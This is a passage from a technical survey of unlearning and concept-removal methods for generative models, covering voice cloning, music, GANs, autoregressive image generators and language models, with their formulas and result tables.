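| Pushing predictions away from the original's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% | 0.810 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.866 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.871 |

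A similarity of 0.169 is about what two different people's voices score. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the removed speakers, harms cloning for everyone. The method below it in the table reaches a low similarity mostly by producing noise, as its word error rate of 47% shows. For TGU, listeners agreed with the automatic scores: their ratings of how much the output resembled a removed speaker's clip fell from 4.44 to 1.28, although they also found the speech somewhat worse than the original model's.

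TGU also worked for one speaker from outside the training data, whose similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. The TGU experiment tests preservation better than the DiffWave experiment because it checks many kept speakers instead of a single permitted voice. But an average over many people can hide harm to the few who sound like a removed speaker. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others with similar voices, but leave open how a provider should handle that.

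### A measure of randomness

The last column gives a measure that Kim and colleagues designed to check that removed speakers really get random voices. For each test item, the edited model reads a text with the speaker's clip, and the original reads it without one. A speaker-recognition network turns both recordings into vectors, and a softmax turns the vectors into probability distributions P and Q. The score is

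$$\text{spk-ZRF}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}(P_i,Q_i),\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),$$

where M is the average of P and Q, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A score of 1 means that the two recordings always look alike to the network. The scale is hard to interpret, because the original model, which copies the voice faithfully, already scores 0.846, and TGU reaches only 0.871.

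The formula also has a flaw. Because the divergence is convex, a model that always produced one average voice could score higher than one that picked voices at random, even though the measure is meant to detect a fixed voice. Suppose that the network describes a voice with two probabilities, and that the original's random voices are (0.9, 0.1) half of the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half. A second model that picks independently between the same two voices matches half of the time and scores 0.73, with logarithms to base 2. A model that always answers with (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.85. A plot of the speaker vectors is better evidence for TGU, since it shows the outputs for different removed speakers thoroughly mixed.

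### Steering the voice without training

Lee, Shin and Lee wanted to avoid a new round of training for every request. Their method, TruS, works on F5-TTS, another flow-matching transformer, while it generates speech. In advance, the operator runs one clip from each of 30 other speakers through the model and averages the activations at every block and generation step. Let P be this average and X the activation for a protected speaker's clip at the same place. TruS computes

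$$S=\frac{X-P}{\lVert X-P\rVert},\qquad X'=X-\alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S,$$

with α = 1.2. If X = (4, 3) and P = (1, 3), then S = (1, 0) and X′ = (−0.8, 3). The average speaker has a 1 in the first position, so the edit doesn't turn the protected speaker into the average one. It goes past zero, as the value-vector projection of Zhou and colleagues does at strengths above 1.

TruS skips the blocks where the protected speaker most closely resembles the average, and in the remaining blocks it edits only the steps where the resemblance is below average. When Lee, Shin and Lee edited all blocks instead, similarity for speakers from the training data fell from 0.477 to 0.462, but the word error rate rose from 3.25% to 3.71%.

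| Protected speakers | Similarity, before → after | Word error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the training data | 0.657 → 0.477 | 3.36% → 3.25% |
| Ten from outside it | 0.668 → 0.488 | 2.03% → 3.26% |
| Ten actors speaking with emotion, also from outside | 0.217 → 0.131 | not reported |

The reductions are nearly the same for people inside and outside the training data, which is the method's main strength, but they are modest. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets limits based on how similar real speakers are to each other. A removal counts as failed if the similarity is above 0.32, and a kept voice counts as preserved at 0.46 or higher. By those limits, F5-TTS with TruS still copies the protected voices, though the limits may not apply exactly to another model and recogniser.

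A separate network rated how well the output matched the emotion in the clip, and the score hardly changed (0.732 before and 0.723 after). However, F5-TTS barely copied these actors' voices to begin with (similarity 0.217), so the test is weak evidence on whether TruS can remove a well-copied voice and keep the emotion.

TruS switches on only for people on the protected list, so permitted speakers get exactly the original model's output. This assumes that the system always identifies the speaker in the clip correctly, which Lee, Shin and Lee didn't test.

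### From one speaker to a hundred

Speaker recognition can fail badly. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that replaces the user's clip with someone else's if it sounds too much like a forbidden speaker. With one forbidden speaker and the recognition network's default threshold, similarity for permitted speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter was evidently replacing nearly everyone's clip. With perfect recognition, similarity stayed at 0.87. A better threshold would probably help, but these results show that TruS's preservation scores depend on a speaker-recognition step that has not yet been built.

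Lertpetchpun and colleagues mainly wanted to change the weights, so that a recipient of the model couldn't skip the protection. They used StyleTTS2, in which a diffusion module produces a vector describing the speaker's style and a decoder turns that vector and the text into speech. They retrained only the diffusion module. Of the speech models in this section, StyleTTS2 comes closest to having the separate conditioning network that Kong and Chaudhuri's method needs.

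The replacement was the style of a randomly chosen permitted speaker. In the teacher-guided version, adapted from TGU, the original diffusion module supplies that style vector. In the encoder-guided version, the vector comes directly from a real recording, and this usually separated the two groups better. An optional extra loss pushes the output away from forbidden voices:

$$\big[\lVert z-z_{\text{target}}\rVert^2-\lVert z-z_{\text{forbidden}}\rVert^2+0.3\big]_+ ,$$

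where z is the vector that the edited module produces and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

The team measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a random output for a permitted speaker resembles that speaker's clip more than a random output for a forbidden speaker resembles its own. A value of 0.5 means that the model treats both groups alike, and 1 means perfect separation. All the forbidden speakers in the table were in the training data.

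| Forbidden speakers | Version | Similarity, permitted | Similarity, forbidden | AUC | Word error rate, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unedited | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 2.7% |
| 1 | encoder-guided | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| 1 | with the extra loss | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 15 | encoder-guided | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 2.9% |
| 15 | with the extra loss | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.9% |
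| 100 | encoder-guided | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| 100 | with the extra loss | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 5.3% |

This recogniser gives unrelated voices a similarity score of about 0.63, so a forbidden speaker's score of 0.77 is still more than halfway from there to the score of a faithful copy. With 100 forbidden speakers, the encoder-guided model copies them almost as well as it copies everyone else. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices are close together, so pushing the output away from one forbidden speaker moves it toward another.

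Speakers from outside the training data were somewhat easier to remove. The best AUC was 0.99 when removing one speaker and 0.81 when removing fifteen, compared with 0.95 and 0.77 for speakers from the training data. But the version that reached 0.81 had a word error rate of 18% on forbidden speakers, so part of the separation may come from damaged speech. The one-speaker comparison also used only one person from each group.

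The study's warning about "worst-case identity leakage" is weaker than it sounds, because the measure behind it doesn't separate leakage from ordinary resemblance. The team compared each output with the most similar of the other forbidden speakers. The similarity averaged 0.91 with 15 forbidden speakers and 0.94 with 100, both above the recogniser's 0.86 threshold for the same person. But the perfect filter, whose outputs copy permitted people, scored exactly the same, apparently because almost any voice has a close match in a large enough group.

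Researchers have now tried teacher-guided removal on three speech models:

| Model | Speakers removed | Similarity, removed | Similarity, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| F5-TTS | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| StyleTTS2 | 15 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.81 |

The three tests didn't all use the same recogniser, so only the changes within a row are comparable. TGU works almost perfectly on the model it was designed for and poorly on the other two. For F5-TTS, Lee, Shin and Lee ran TGU's released code to compare it with TruS, and training took 430 hours on two graphics cards. More tuning might improve the result. But TGU lost most of its effect between VoiceBox and F5-TTS even though both are flow-matching transformers that copy a voice from a clip. ESD showed a similar drop from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.

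### Requests that arrive one at a time

All these experiments remove a whole group of speakers at once, but real requests come in over months. A provider that honours the right to erasure has to delete each person's recordings after handling the request, so later training can't include them. Kim, Kang and colleagues simulated this on VoiceBox with one speaker per request. The table tracks the first two speakers removed and the average for kept speakers.

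| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | First speaker, after request 2 | First speaker, after request 3 | Second speaker, after request 3 | Kept speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.649 |
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.315 |
| TGU with update normalisation | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
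| TGU with selective fine-tuning | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.557 |

When TGU is used to remove a second person's voice, the model regains most of its ability to copy the first person's. Part of the training has the model copy permitted speakers, and none of it still trains the model not to copy the first speaker. Because VoiceBox generalises so well to new voices, this training also improves its copying of the first speaker. SGU continues to prevent copying of the removed voices, but the model loses half of its ability to copy any voice.

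Update normalisation limits how far the weights move, and selective fine-tuning changes only the most important weights. Both methods come from research on image diffusion models, where the usual concern is that repeated removals degrade the model. Here, they protect the kept speakers' voices but do not prevent the removed voices from returning.

CORTIS, the team's own method, first chooses which weights may change. It estimates each weight's importance from the squared gradients of the loss, and selects the 30% of weights that matter most for the new speaker relative to their importance for earlier removals and kept speakers. After each removal, it stores the main directions in which training pushed the weights, as the columns of a matrix U. During later removals, it takes those directions out of every weight update δ:

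$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^\top\delta .$$

If the first removal moved the weights along (1, 0) and the second would move them by (−2, 3), the procedure applies only (0, 3), because the −2 would undo part of the first removal. Without this projection, the first two speakers' scores returned to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request.

In a run of five requests, every removed speaker stayed below 0.2. Each request took about 3.5 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, compared with 29 hours for TGU. CORTIS keeps no recordings, but it keeps the importance scores and the directions in U, which are calculated from recordings. It is unclear whether a privacy regulator would accept this. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested only VoiceBox and did not try to recover the removed voices by further training.

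### Removing songs from a music model

Music generators usually take text prompts, as image generators do, but complaints about them often concern particular recordings. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied two existing unlearning methods to MusicGen-small, an autoregressive transformer that builds music from compressed audio tokens. MusicGen's developers trained it on 20,000 hours of licensed music, partly from the stock-music site Pond5, and Kim's team tried to remove about 500 of the Pond5 tracks. They used gradient ascent for 10,000 steps and, separately, random labelling, which pairs each track's description with some other target, for 1,000 steps. Training for more steps made the model collapse.

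The researchers used three measures. FAD is the audio counterpart of FID, KL compares the kinds of sound that a classifier detects in the generated and the real music, and CLAP measures how well music fits its description. The researchers wanted FAD and KL to rise and CLAP to fall on the tracks to forget, and all three to stay the same on MusicCaps, a separate collection that represented all other music.

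| Version | Forget: FAD | Forget: KL | Forget: CLAP | Other music: FAD | Other music: KL | Other music: CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 1.23 | 0.349 | 4.91 | 1.45 | 0.280 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.87 | 1.16 | 0.351 | 9.46 | 1.78 | 0.226 |
| Random labelling | 3.88 | 1.23 | 0.320 | 9.93 | 1.70 | 0.239 |

FAD rose by 16% on the tracks to forget and roughly doubled on other music, so both methods damaged other music more than the target tracks. The team concludes that existing unlearning methods are not effective when applied directly to text-to-music models. That is fair for these two methods, but neither, as described, includes a loss term to protect other music, and gradient ascent also failed on VoiceBox. We can't tell from this experiment how methods with such a term, like Concept Ablation or SalUn, would perform.

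The measures also don't quite fit the goal. If the 500 tracks last three minutes each, they make up 25 of the 20,000 hours. A model trained without them would presumably still write a decent upbeat pop song, so a worse FAD on their descriptions isn't a sign of successful unlearning. A more direct test would be to check whether the model can reproduce any of the 500 tracks before the edit and whether it still can afterwards. Kim, Kim and colleagues say that the field needs clearer definitions of what to remove, since a song combines melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre, and permissible influence is hard to separate from copying.

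Artists are also difficult to remove. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) shows that in ACE-Step 1.5, a model that turns lyrics into songs, a linear classifier can identify the artist associated with a set of lyrics from the lyric encoder's output, even when the artist is not named. Blocking the name would leave that information in place. The result does not show whether the finished song sounds like the artist.

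### Instruments, vocals, tempo and genre

Removing an instrument from music is closer to removing an object from a picture. *SMITIN* (2024), which steers a music transformer as it continues a recording, reports that prompts such as "no" or "remove" followed by an instrument's name failed to take the instrument out. Steering the model's activations worked better for guitar and piano than for drums and bass, which tended to remain.

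Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, looked for the layers that control such ingredients in three models: AudioLDM2, a U-Net, and two transformers, Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step. All three read the prompt through cross-attention. The team took pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as violin and trumpet. They generated music from the trumpet prompt but gave one layer the keys and values from the violin prompt, and then measured how much the result sounded like a violin. The layer's influence is

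$$I=\frac{s_{\text{one layer}}-s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{all layers}}-s_{\text{none}}},$$

where s is the similarity between the music and the word "violin" when one layer, no layer or every layer gets the violin prompt. If the three similarities are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.50, the layer has an influence of 0.5.

| Model | Cross-attention layers with an average influence of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 7 of 64 |
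| Stable Audio Open | 3 of 24 |
| ACE-Step | 2 of 24 |

The averages cover vocals, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres. The same few layers mattered for most of these concepts, whereas studies of image generators tend to find that different kinds of concept depend on different layers. When the team steered every layer except these few, the music often barely moved toward the requested concept.

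Staniszewski and colleagues adjusted concepts in ACE-Step rather than removing them. They turned nine concepts up or down by adding a vector to the activations, and their main score averages both directions. They did not test whether a user could still get a violin by asking for one. The best layers to change also depended on the method. Restricting a simple steering vector to the two layers improved its score by 39%, but the same restriction made the score 21% worse for Concept Sliders, a method from image models that trains small changes to the weights. Someone who edits weights therefore can't assume that these two layers are the right ones.

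### The same removal test on pictures and sounds

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Concept with Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, used the same procedure to remove concepts from existing images and audio files. To remove a church from a picture, for example, the diffusion model first runs backwards with the prompt "church" until it reaches the noise that would have produced the picture. It then generates forwards from that noise with an empty prompt. The church usually disappears, and material from the surroundings fills the gap.

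The team applied the procedure to 95 photographs of ten kinds of object, and an object detector no longer found the object in 80% of them. They then repeated it in AudioLDM 2 with 140 clips from 28 classes of sound, and report the same trend. They had a captioning program describe each clip and checked whether the description contained the name of the class. This is a looser test than an object detector, because a caption can use a synonym or leave out a quiet sound. The team also compared each edited file with the original, so the counts don't show how many sounds would vanish if the model only rebuilt the clip with the correct prompt.

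The full method, ScalingConcept, reuses the guidance formula with a factor ω in place of 1 + w. Values of ω below 1 suppress the concept and values above 1 strengthen it. The procedure needs only a diffusion model that can predict noise with and without a prompt, so it carries over easily. But it leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so anyone can still generate a church or a dog's bark from a prompt.

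This appears to be the closest thing to a shared test of removal in image and audio generators since Kong and Chaudhuri's experiments in 2023, though its image and audio halves use different detectors. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) presents one unlearning procedure for vision and audio, but its models recognise images and speech rather than generate them. A classifier can forget a speaker by no longer giving the right label, which is much easier than making a generator stop imitating one voice while it still imitates all others.

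### Compared with images, part by part

| | Images | Voices | Music and other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | usually a word or a set of prompts | clips of a person | a set of tracks, an artist, or a named instrument or sound |
| Replacement | empty prompt, broader term or sibling | random voice, or a permitted speaker | random target, opposite concept or empty prompt |
| Place of intervention | text encoder, cross-attention or the whole denoiser | whole model, style module or activations | whole model, or a few cross-attention layers |
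| Measure of removal | detectors and CLIP | speaker similarity | FAD, CLAP or captions |
| Measure of preservation | FID, CLIP and neighbouring concepts | similarity and word error rate for other speakers | FAD on other music, or distance from the unedited track |

The target differs most for voices, because a new clip can belong to it to varying degrees. The replacement carries over better, since TGU's missing clip serves much the same purpose as the empty prompt for images. Speech has a better outcome in one respect, because the text still determines the words and a listener hears a complete sentence in another voice.

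Where to intervene in a model depends on how it takes in the target. The audio models AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step have the key and value matrices that UCE edits, so they resemble the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 more than the speech model VoiceBox. VoiceBox mixes the audio clip, the text and the noisy speech starting at the first layer, so TGU has to retrain the whole network.

Removal is easier to measure in speech than in images. Word error rate shows when a method has "removed" a voice by producing noise, while FID doesn't distinguish a changed picture from a broken one as clearly. Music has no comparable check, and none of the studies above tests whether removing a violin also affects similar instruments, such as the viola.

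Several methods known from images have now run on audio:

| Method | Audio model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | VoiceBox, MusicGen | damages other outputs badly |
| Random labelling | MusicGen | the same |
| Update normalisation, selective fine-tuning | VoiceBox | earlier removals come undone |
| Concept Sliders | ACE-Step | adjusts concepts up and down; no removal test |
| Generation from an empty prompt after running backwards | AudioLDM 2 | removes sounds from existing clips |

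The audio studies discussed here did not test ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, SAFREE or AdaVD. Some of these methods begin with an encoded word, so they have no obvious starting point for voices, but this obstacle does not arise for music. UCE's formula would apply unchanged to ACE-Step's cross-attention, though its weak results on the Wan2.1 video model, which also has the matrices it needs, are a reason for modest expectations. The edit takes seconds on an image model, so an owner of ACE-Step could easily try it on all 24 layers and on only the two influential ones, then prompt each edited model for a violin, a viola and a string quartet.

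## Models with no separate path for the instruction

Many of the methods so far change a part of the network that handles only the instruction, but some generators have no such part. An unconditional GAN takes no instruction, and language models and some newer image models process the instruction with the same weights that produce the output. A procedure claimed to work on every architecture has to work on these designs too.

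### Removing a region of outputs from a GAN

An unconditional GAN takes no instruction, so the owner has to describe the unwanted pictures directly. In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri accept three kinds of description: a set of example pictures, a program that labels pictures "valid" or "invalid", or a classifier that outputs a probability. The goal is the training data distribution restricted to pictures outside the unwanted set Ω. The remaining pictures take over the probability of the removed ones, as in TILDE, so the owner doesn't choose a replacement.

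A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Kong and Chaudhuri resume this training with different material. The "real" pictures are now the training pictures outside Ω, and the "fake" ones come from the mixture

$$p_{\text{fake}}=\lambda\,p_G+(1-\lambda)\,p_\Omega ,$$

where p_G is the generator's own output and p_Ω a distribution over unwanted pictures. The discriminator learns to reject an airplane however realistic it looks, so the generator does badly whenever it draws one. With training targets such as 0.9 for real and 0.1 for fake, the best possible generator reproduces exactly the restricted distribution. For λ = 0.8, the ideal discriminator then gives every permitted picture a score of (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1)/1.8 ≈ 0.54 and every unwanted one 0.1.

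If the owner has a classifier f(x) that is close to 0 for unwanted pictures, the method also lowers the discriminator's score D(x) directly. Wherever f(x) falls below a threshold, it replaces D(x) with 0.1 + (D(x) − 0.1)f(x). A realistic airplane with D = 0.7 and f = 0.05 then scores only 0.13. The generator can also follow the gradient of f, which gives a direction for changing the picture.

The tests used small GANs trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The concept to remove was the digit 0 in MNIST and airplanes in CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small colour photographs.

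| Dataset | Extra epochs | Target before | After, with examples | After, with yes/no program | After, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 11% | 0.008% | 0.006% | 0.005% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 13% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 1.16% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 6.2% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

A label classifier counts the outputs that still show the removed concept. The last version also trains against a classifier, so it might have learned to produce outputs that get mislabeled. This effect is probably small, because the version with examples uses no classifier during training and does about as well. Random inputs that used to produce airplanes now produce other things with a similar overall look.

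Deleting the data worked less well. After Kong and Chaudhuri removed pictures related to the target from CIFAR-10 and retrained for 200 epochs, 6.2% of the outputs still counted as airplanes. To see how this can happen, suppose a model fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values more than 1.5 from the mean are forbidden. Deleting those data points and refitting the curve makes it narrower, but about 4% of its outputs still land in the forbidden region, down from 13%. Deletion also can't remove faults that were never in the training data. The MNIST generator sometimes left white pixels along the edge of the picture, which no training image had, and redaction cut the share of such pictures from 0.11% to as little as 0.004%.

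The goal makes sense for any generator, but the training procedure needs a discriminator, and diffusion models and language models don't normally have one.

### Image models that work like language models

Janus-Pro is a language model that continues a prompt with tokens for small patches of an image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, tried to move ESD to it. Their training target is

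$$h'(c)\leftarrow h(\hat c)-\eta\,[h(c)-h(\hat c)],$$

where h is the model's internal prediction for an image token, c a prompt with the target, and ĉ the same prompt with something else in its place. This is the formula that covers both ESD and Concept Ablation, with h instead of the predicted noise. When they trained on patches picked at random, parts of the pictures fell apart. Removing "nudity" also had no effect on prompts with the word "naked".

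The damage to the pictures has to do with the order of generation. Each patch depends on the ones before it, so a correction to one token by itself disturbs the rest. EAR therefore divides the sequence into windows, adds up the loss over a window W, and changes the weights only at the end of it:

$$L_W=\sum_{t\in W}\lVert h'_t(c)-h_t(\hat c)\rVert^2 .$$

As written, this loss corresponds to η = 0, although the reported setting is η = 1. The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh. Fan and colleagues suggest that targets covering more of the picture need longer windows. That is hard to reconcile with the Van Gogh result, because his style covers the whole picture but worked best with the shortest window.

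Most patches are also unrelated to the target, and training on them only harms the model. EAR discards the update for any window with a loss below 0.05. In a picture of a church under a blue sky, both prompts give similar predictions for the sky, so those windows have little influence on the weights. Because L_W is a sum, the fixed cutoff is stricter for short windows, equivalent to an average loss of 0.0005 per token in a window of 100 tokens and about 0.002 in a window of 24.

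To cover synonyms, several language models generated pairs of prompts with and without the target concept. A classifier then kept only the pairs for which Janus-Pro produced an image of the target from the first prompt but not from the second. EAR trains only the first five layers, because training four removed too little and training eight or more damaged other concepts.

| Target | Present before | Present after | FID on ordinary captions (25.4 before) |
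|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% | 24.8% | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 32.3 |

Erasing nudity doubled FID, which Fan and colleagues call a moderate loss of quality, and a quarter of the prompts still produced nudity. The nudity prompts had not gone through the filter, which may partly explain these results. The paper compares EAR with ESD only through sample images, so we don't know how much EAR improves on ESD.

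### Training on preferred and rejected pictures

LlamaGen also builds images token by token. In *VCE*, Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that plain fine-tuning of LlamaGen removes too much. If the model learns to answer a prompt for a guitar in Picasso's style with a neutral picture, it loses guitars as well as the style.

They therefore built pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the target. LlamaGen draws the original prompt, a vision-language model describes the result without mentioning the target, and LlamaGen draws that description. With 800 such pairs per target, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models that makes a preferred output more likely and a rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy. With y⁺ for the preferred picture, y⁻ for the rejected one and |y| for the number of tokens, the loss is

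$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p'(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p'(y^-\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength, and x is the prompt with some words dropped at random so that the model doesn't tie the lesson to one wording. Ordinary DPO doesn't divide by the number of tokens, and with it training collapsed. If the log-probability of each of 1,000 tokens rises by 0.01, the sum rises by 10 and the average by only 0.01, so without the division tiny changes swing the loss from one extreme to the other.

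VCE reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in LlamaGen's pictures for the I2P prompts from 269 to 46. CRE, a method for diffusion models that edits activations, reduced the count to 47, but 34 of those were exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. CLIP still recognised the other four kinds of object in 97% of pictures after VCE removed cars, but in only 62% after it removed horses.

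AdaVD did badly here, lowering the CLIP score for other artists (from 26.7 to 22.0) more than the score for Van Gogh (from 27.0 to 23.3). VCE lowered the Van Gogh score to 21.2 and the score for other artists only to 25.7. However, Han and colleagues applied AdaVD to the keys as well as the values, a combination that had done far more damage on FLUX, so these results probably understate how well AdaVD works.

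Han and colleagues also applied VCE to FLUX, where it cut detections from 605 to 190, slightly below EraseAnything's 199. The picture pairs can be used unchanged, but the loss can't, because FLUX is a diffusion model and doesn't assign probabilities to tokens, so the loss needs some substitute for them.

A separate path for the text doesn't solve the problem of order either. Switti and similar scale-by-scale models have cross-attention, but *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) reports that the usual diffusion objective ruins them because errors at the coarse scales accumulate at the finer ones. The paper therefore supplies image tokens from the original model during training, so that only the response to the text has to change. *SACE* (2026) trains only on the first scale, which determines the picture's subject. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) edits only selected combinations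 of layer, scale and position.

### Giving the text its own weights again

In Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0, text and image tokens share all the attention projections. According to *Z-Erase*, fine-tuning these projections in a single layer ruins the image, while fine-tuning the feed-forward layers removes almost nothing. Setting the attention to the target's word to zero works, but fails when a user misspells the word, such as "Eiffle" for "Eiffel".

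Z-Erase adds a correction that applies to text tokens only. For the token matrix H and a shared projection W, the layer computes

$$H'=HW+S_T\,H\,\Delta W,$$

where S_T is a diagonal matrix with ones for text tokens and zeros for image tokens. Text thus passes through W + ΔW, and the image still passes through W. In effect, Z-Erase rebuilds the separate path that the model's designers had done away with. This has a drawback for anyone who wants to release the weights. One matrix can't equal both W and W + ΔW, so the owner can't merge the correction into W, and a recipient can leave it out, as with SPM's gate.

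In this arrangement, Z-Erase trains with ESD's loss and a penalty on attention to the words naming the target concept, under the same limit on damage as EraseAnything++. The table gives results for Z-Image Turbo on the I2P prompts, along with FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions.

| Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 32.0 | 27.1 |
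| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.4 | 21.7 |

The older fine-tuning methods in the table also used Z-Erase's text-only updates. On HunyuanImage-3.0, with the same settings, Z-Erase cut detections from 628 to 145, while FID rose only from 23.1 to 23.6. This is good evidence that the method transfers between models, though the two models tested share the same design.

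The results for objects are much weaker. Across ten objects such as churches, cats and pizza, Z-Erase lowered a CLIP-based score less for the removed object (from 24.7 to 23.1) than for the objects that should stay (from 32.1 to 28.9). It did better with artists, lowering the score from 33.6 to 26.1 for the removed styles and only from 27.6 to 26.9 for the others.

### Making a language model write like a novice

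In a language model, the prompt and output consist of the same kind of token, and the target is often a body of knowledge that no single word stands for. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which applies the idea behind ESD to text. Gandikota also led the work on ESD.

The owner writes two introductions, c₋ for an expert on the target subject and c₊ for a novice. The model can compute how likely each next token is after either introduction, and training aims for

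$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into η times the difference between two log-probabilities, which corresponds to the bracketed term in ESD. Suppose the model gives a correct technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. The expert introduction changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice introduction changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the new weights are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the technical term's probability drops to about 9% after normalization.

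ELM needs texts on the subject to be removed, whereas ESD needs only its name. For biology, ELM used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters. Training changes small adapters in the early layers, and a second loss term preserves the model's predictions on other texts. Without this term, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped to 23.6%, no better than guessing. For smaller models, a third term trains on text generated from the target distribution, because otherwise the model wrote gibberish when asked about the removed subject.

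The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Random guessing would get 25% of them right.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% |

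An older method, RMU, pushes the activations for the target subject toward a random vector, much as Lee, Kim and Hwang did with CLIP's text encoder. On Zephyr-7B, it removed about as much as ELM and did slightly better on MMLU (57.5%). The main difference was that RMU's text on the removed subject was much harder for a separate language model to predict, with a perplexity of 24.8 against 10.9 for ELM's. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, RMU did clearly worse than ELM, scoring 49.4% against 33.3% on biology and 40.1% against 57.2% on MMLU.

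ELM also worked on fiction, lowering Llama 2's score on questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, which is still well above chance. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that edited models do somewhat worse on neighbouring subjects and can give fluent answers that make little sense. When asked how two families of viruses differ, one edited model answered that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant". A model that imitates a novice may therefore give wrong answers, so an owner who prefers refusals needs a different replacement behaviour. Even when the test score is low, further training might restore the facts.

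### One activation map for text and images

ELM adapts an image method to text, while *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) presents a single method designed for both text and image models. It edits activations while the model runs, and needs only a few hundred example prompts with the unwanted property and a few hundred without it.

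Each activation gets its own map, T(a) = ωa + β. The method records the activation for both groups of prompts, averaging over tokens, and sorts each list by size. With a₍ᵢ₎ for the sorted values from the unwanted group and b₍ᵢ₎ for those from the other, it fits a straight line:

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)(b_{(i)}-\bar b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\,\bar a .$$

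If toxic sentences give the values 1, 2 and 3, and harmless ones 2, 4 and 6, then ω = 2 and β = 0, and the map sends one list exactly to the other. Many earlier steering methods only add the difference of the averages. That would give 3, 4 and 5, which has the right centre but too little spread, and Rodríguez and colleagues argue that such values can fall outside what the rest of the network is used to. (The formula printed in their paper has the squared b terms in the denominator. It would give ω = 0.5 here, which is not the least-squares answer.)

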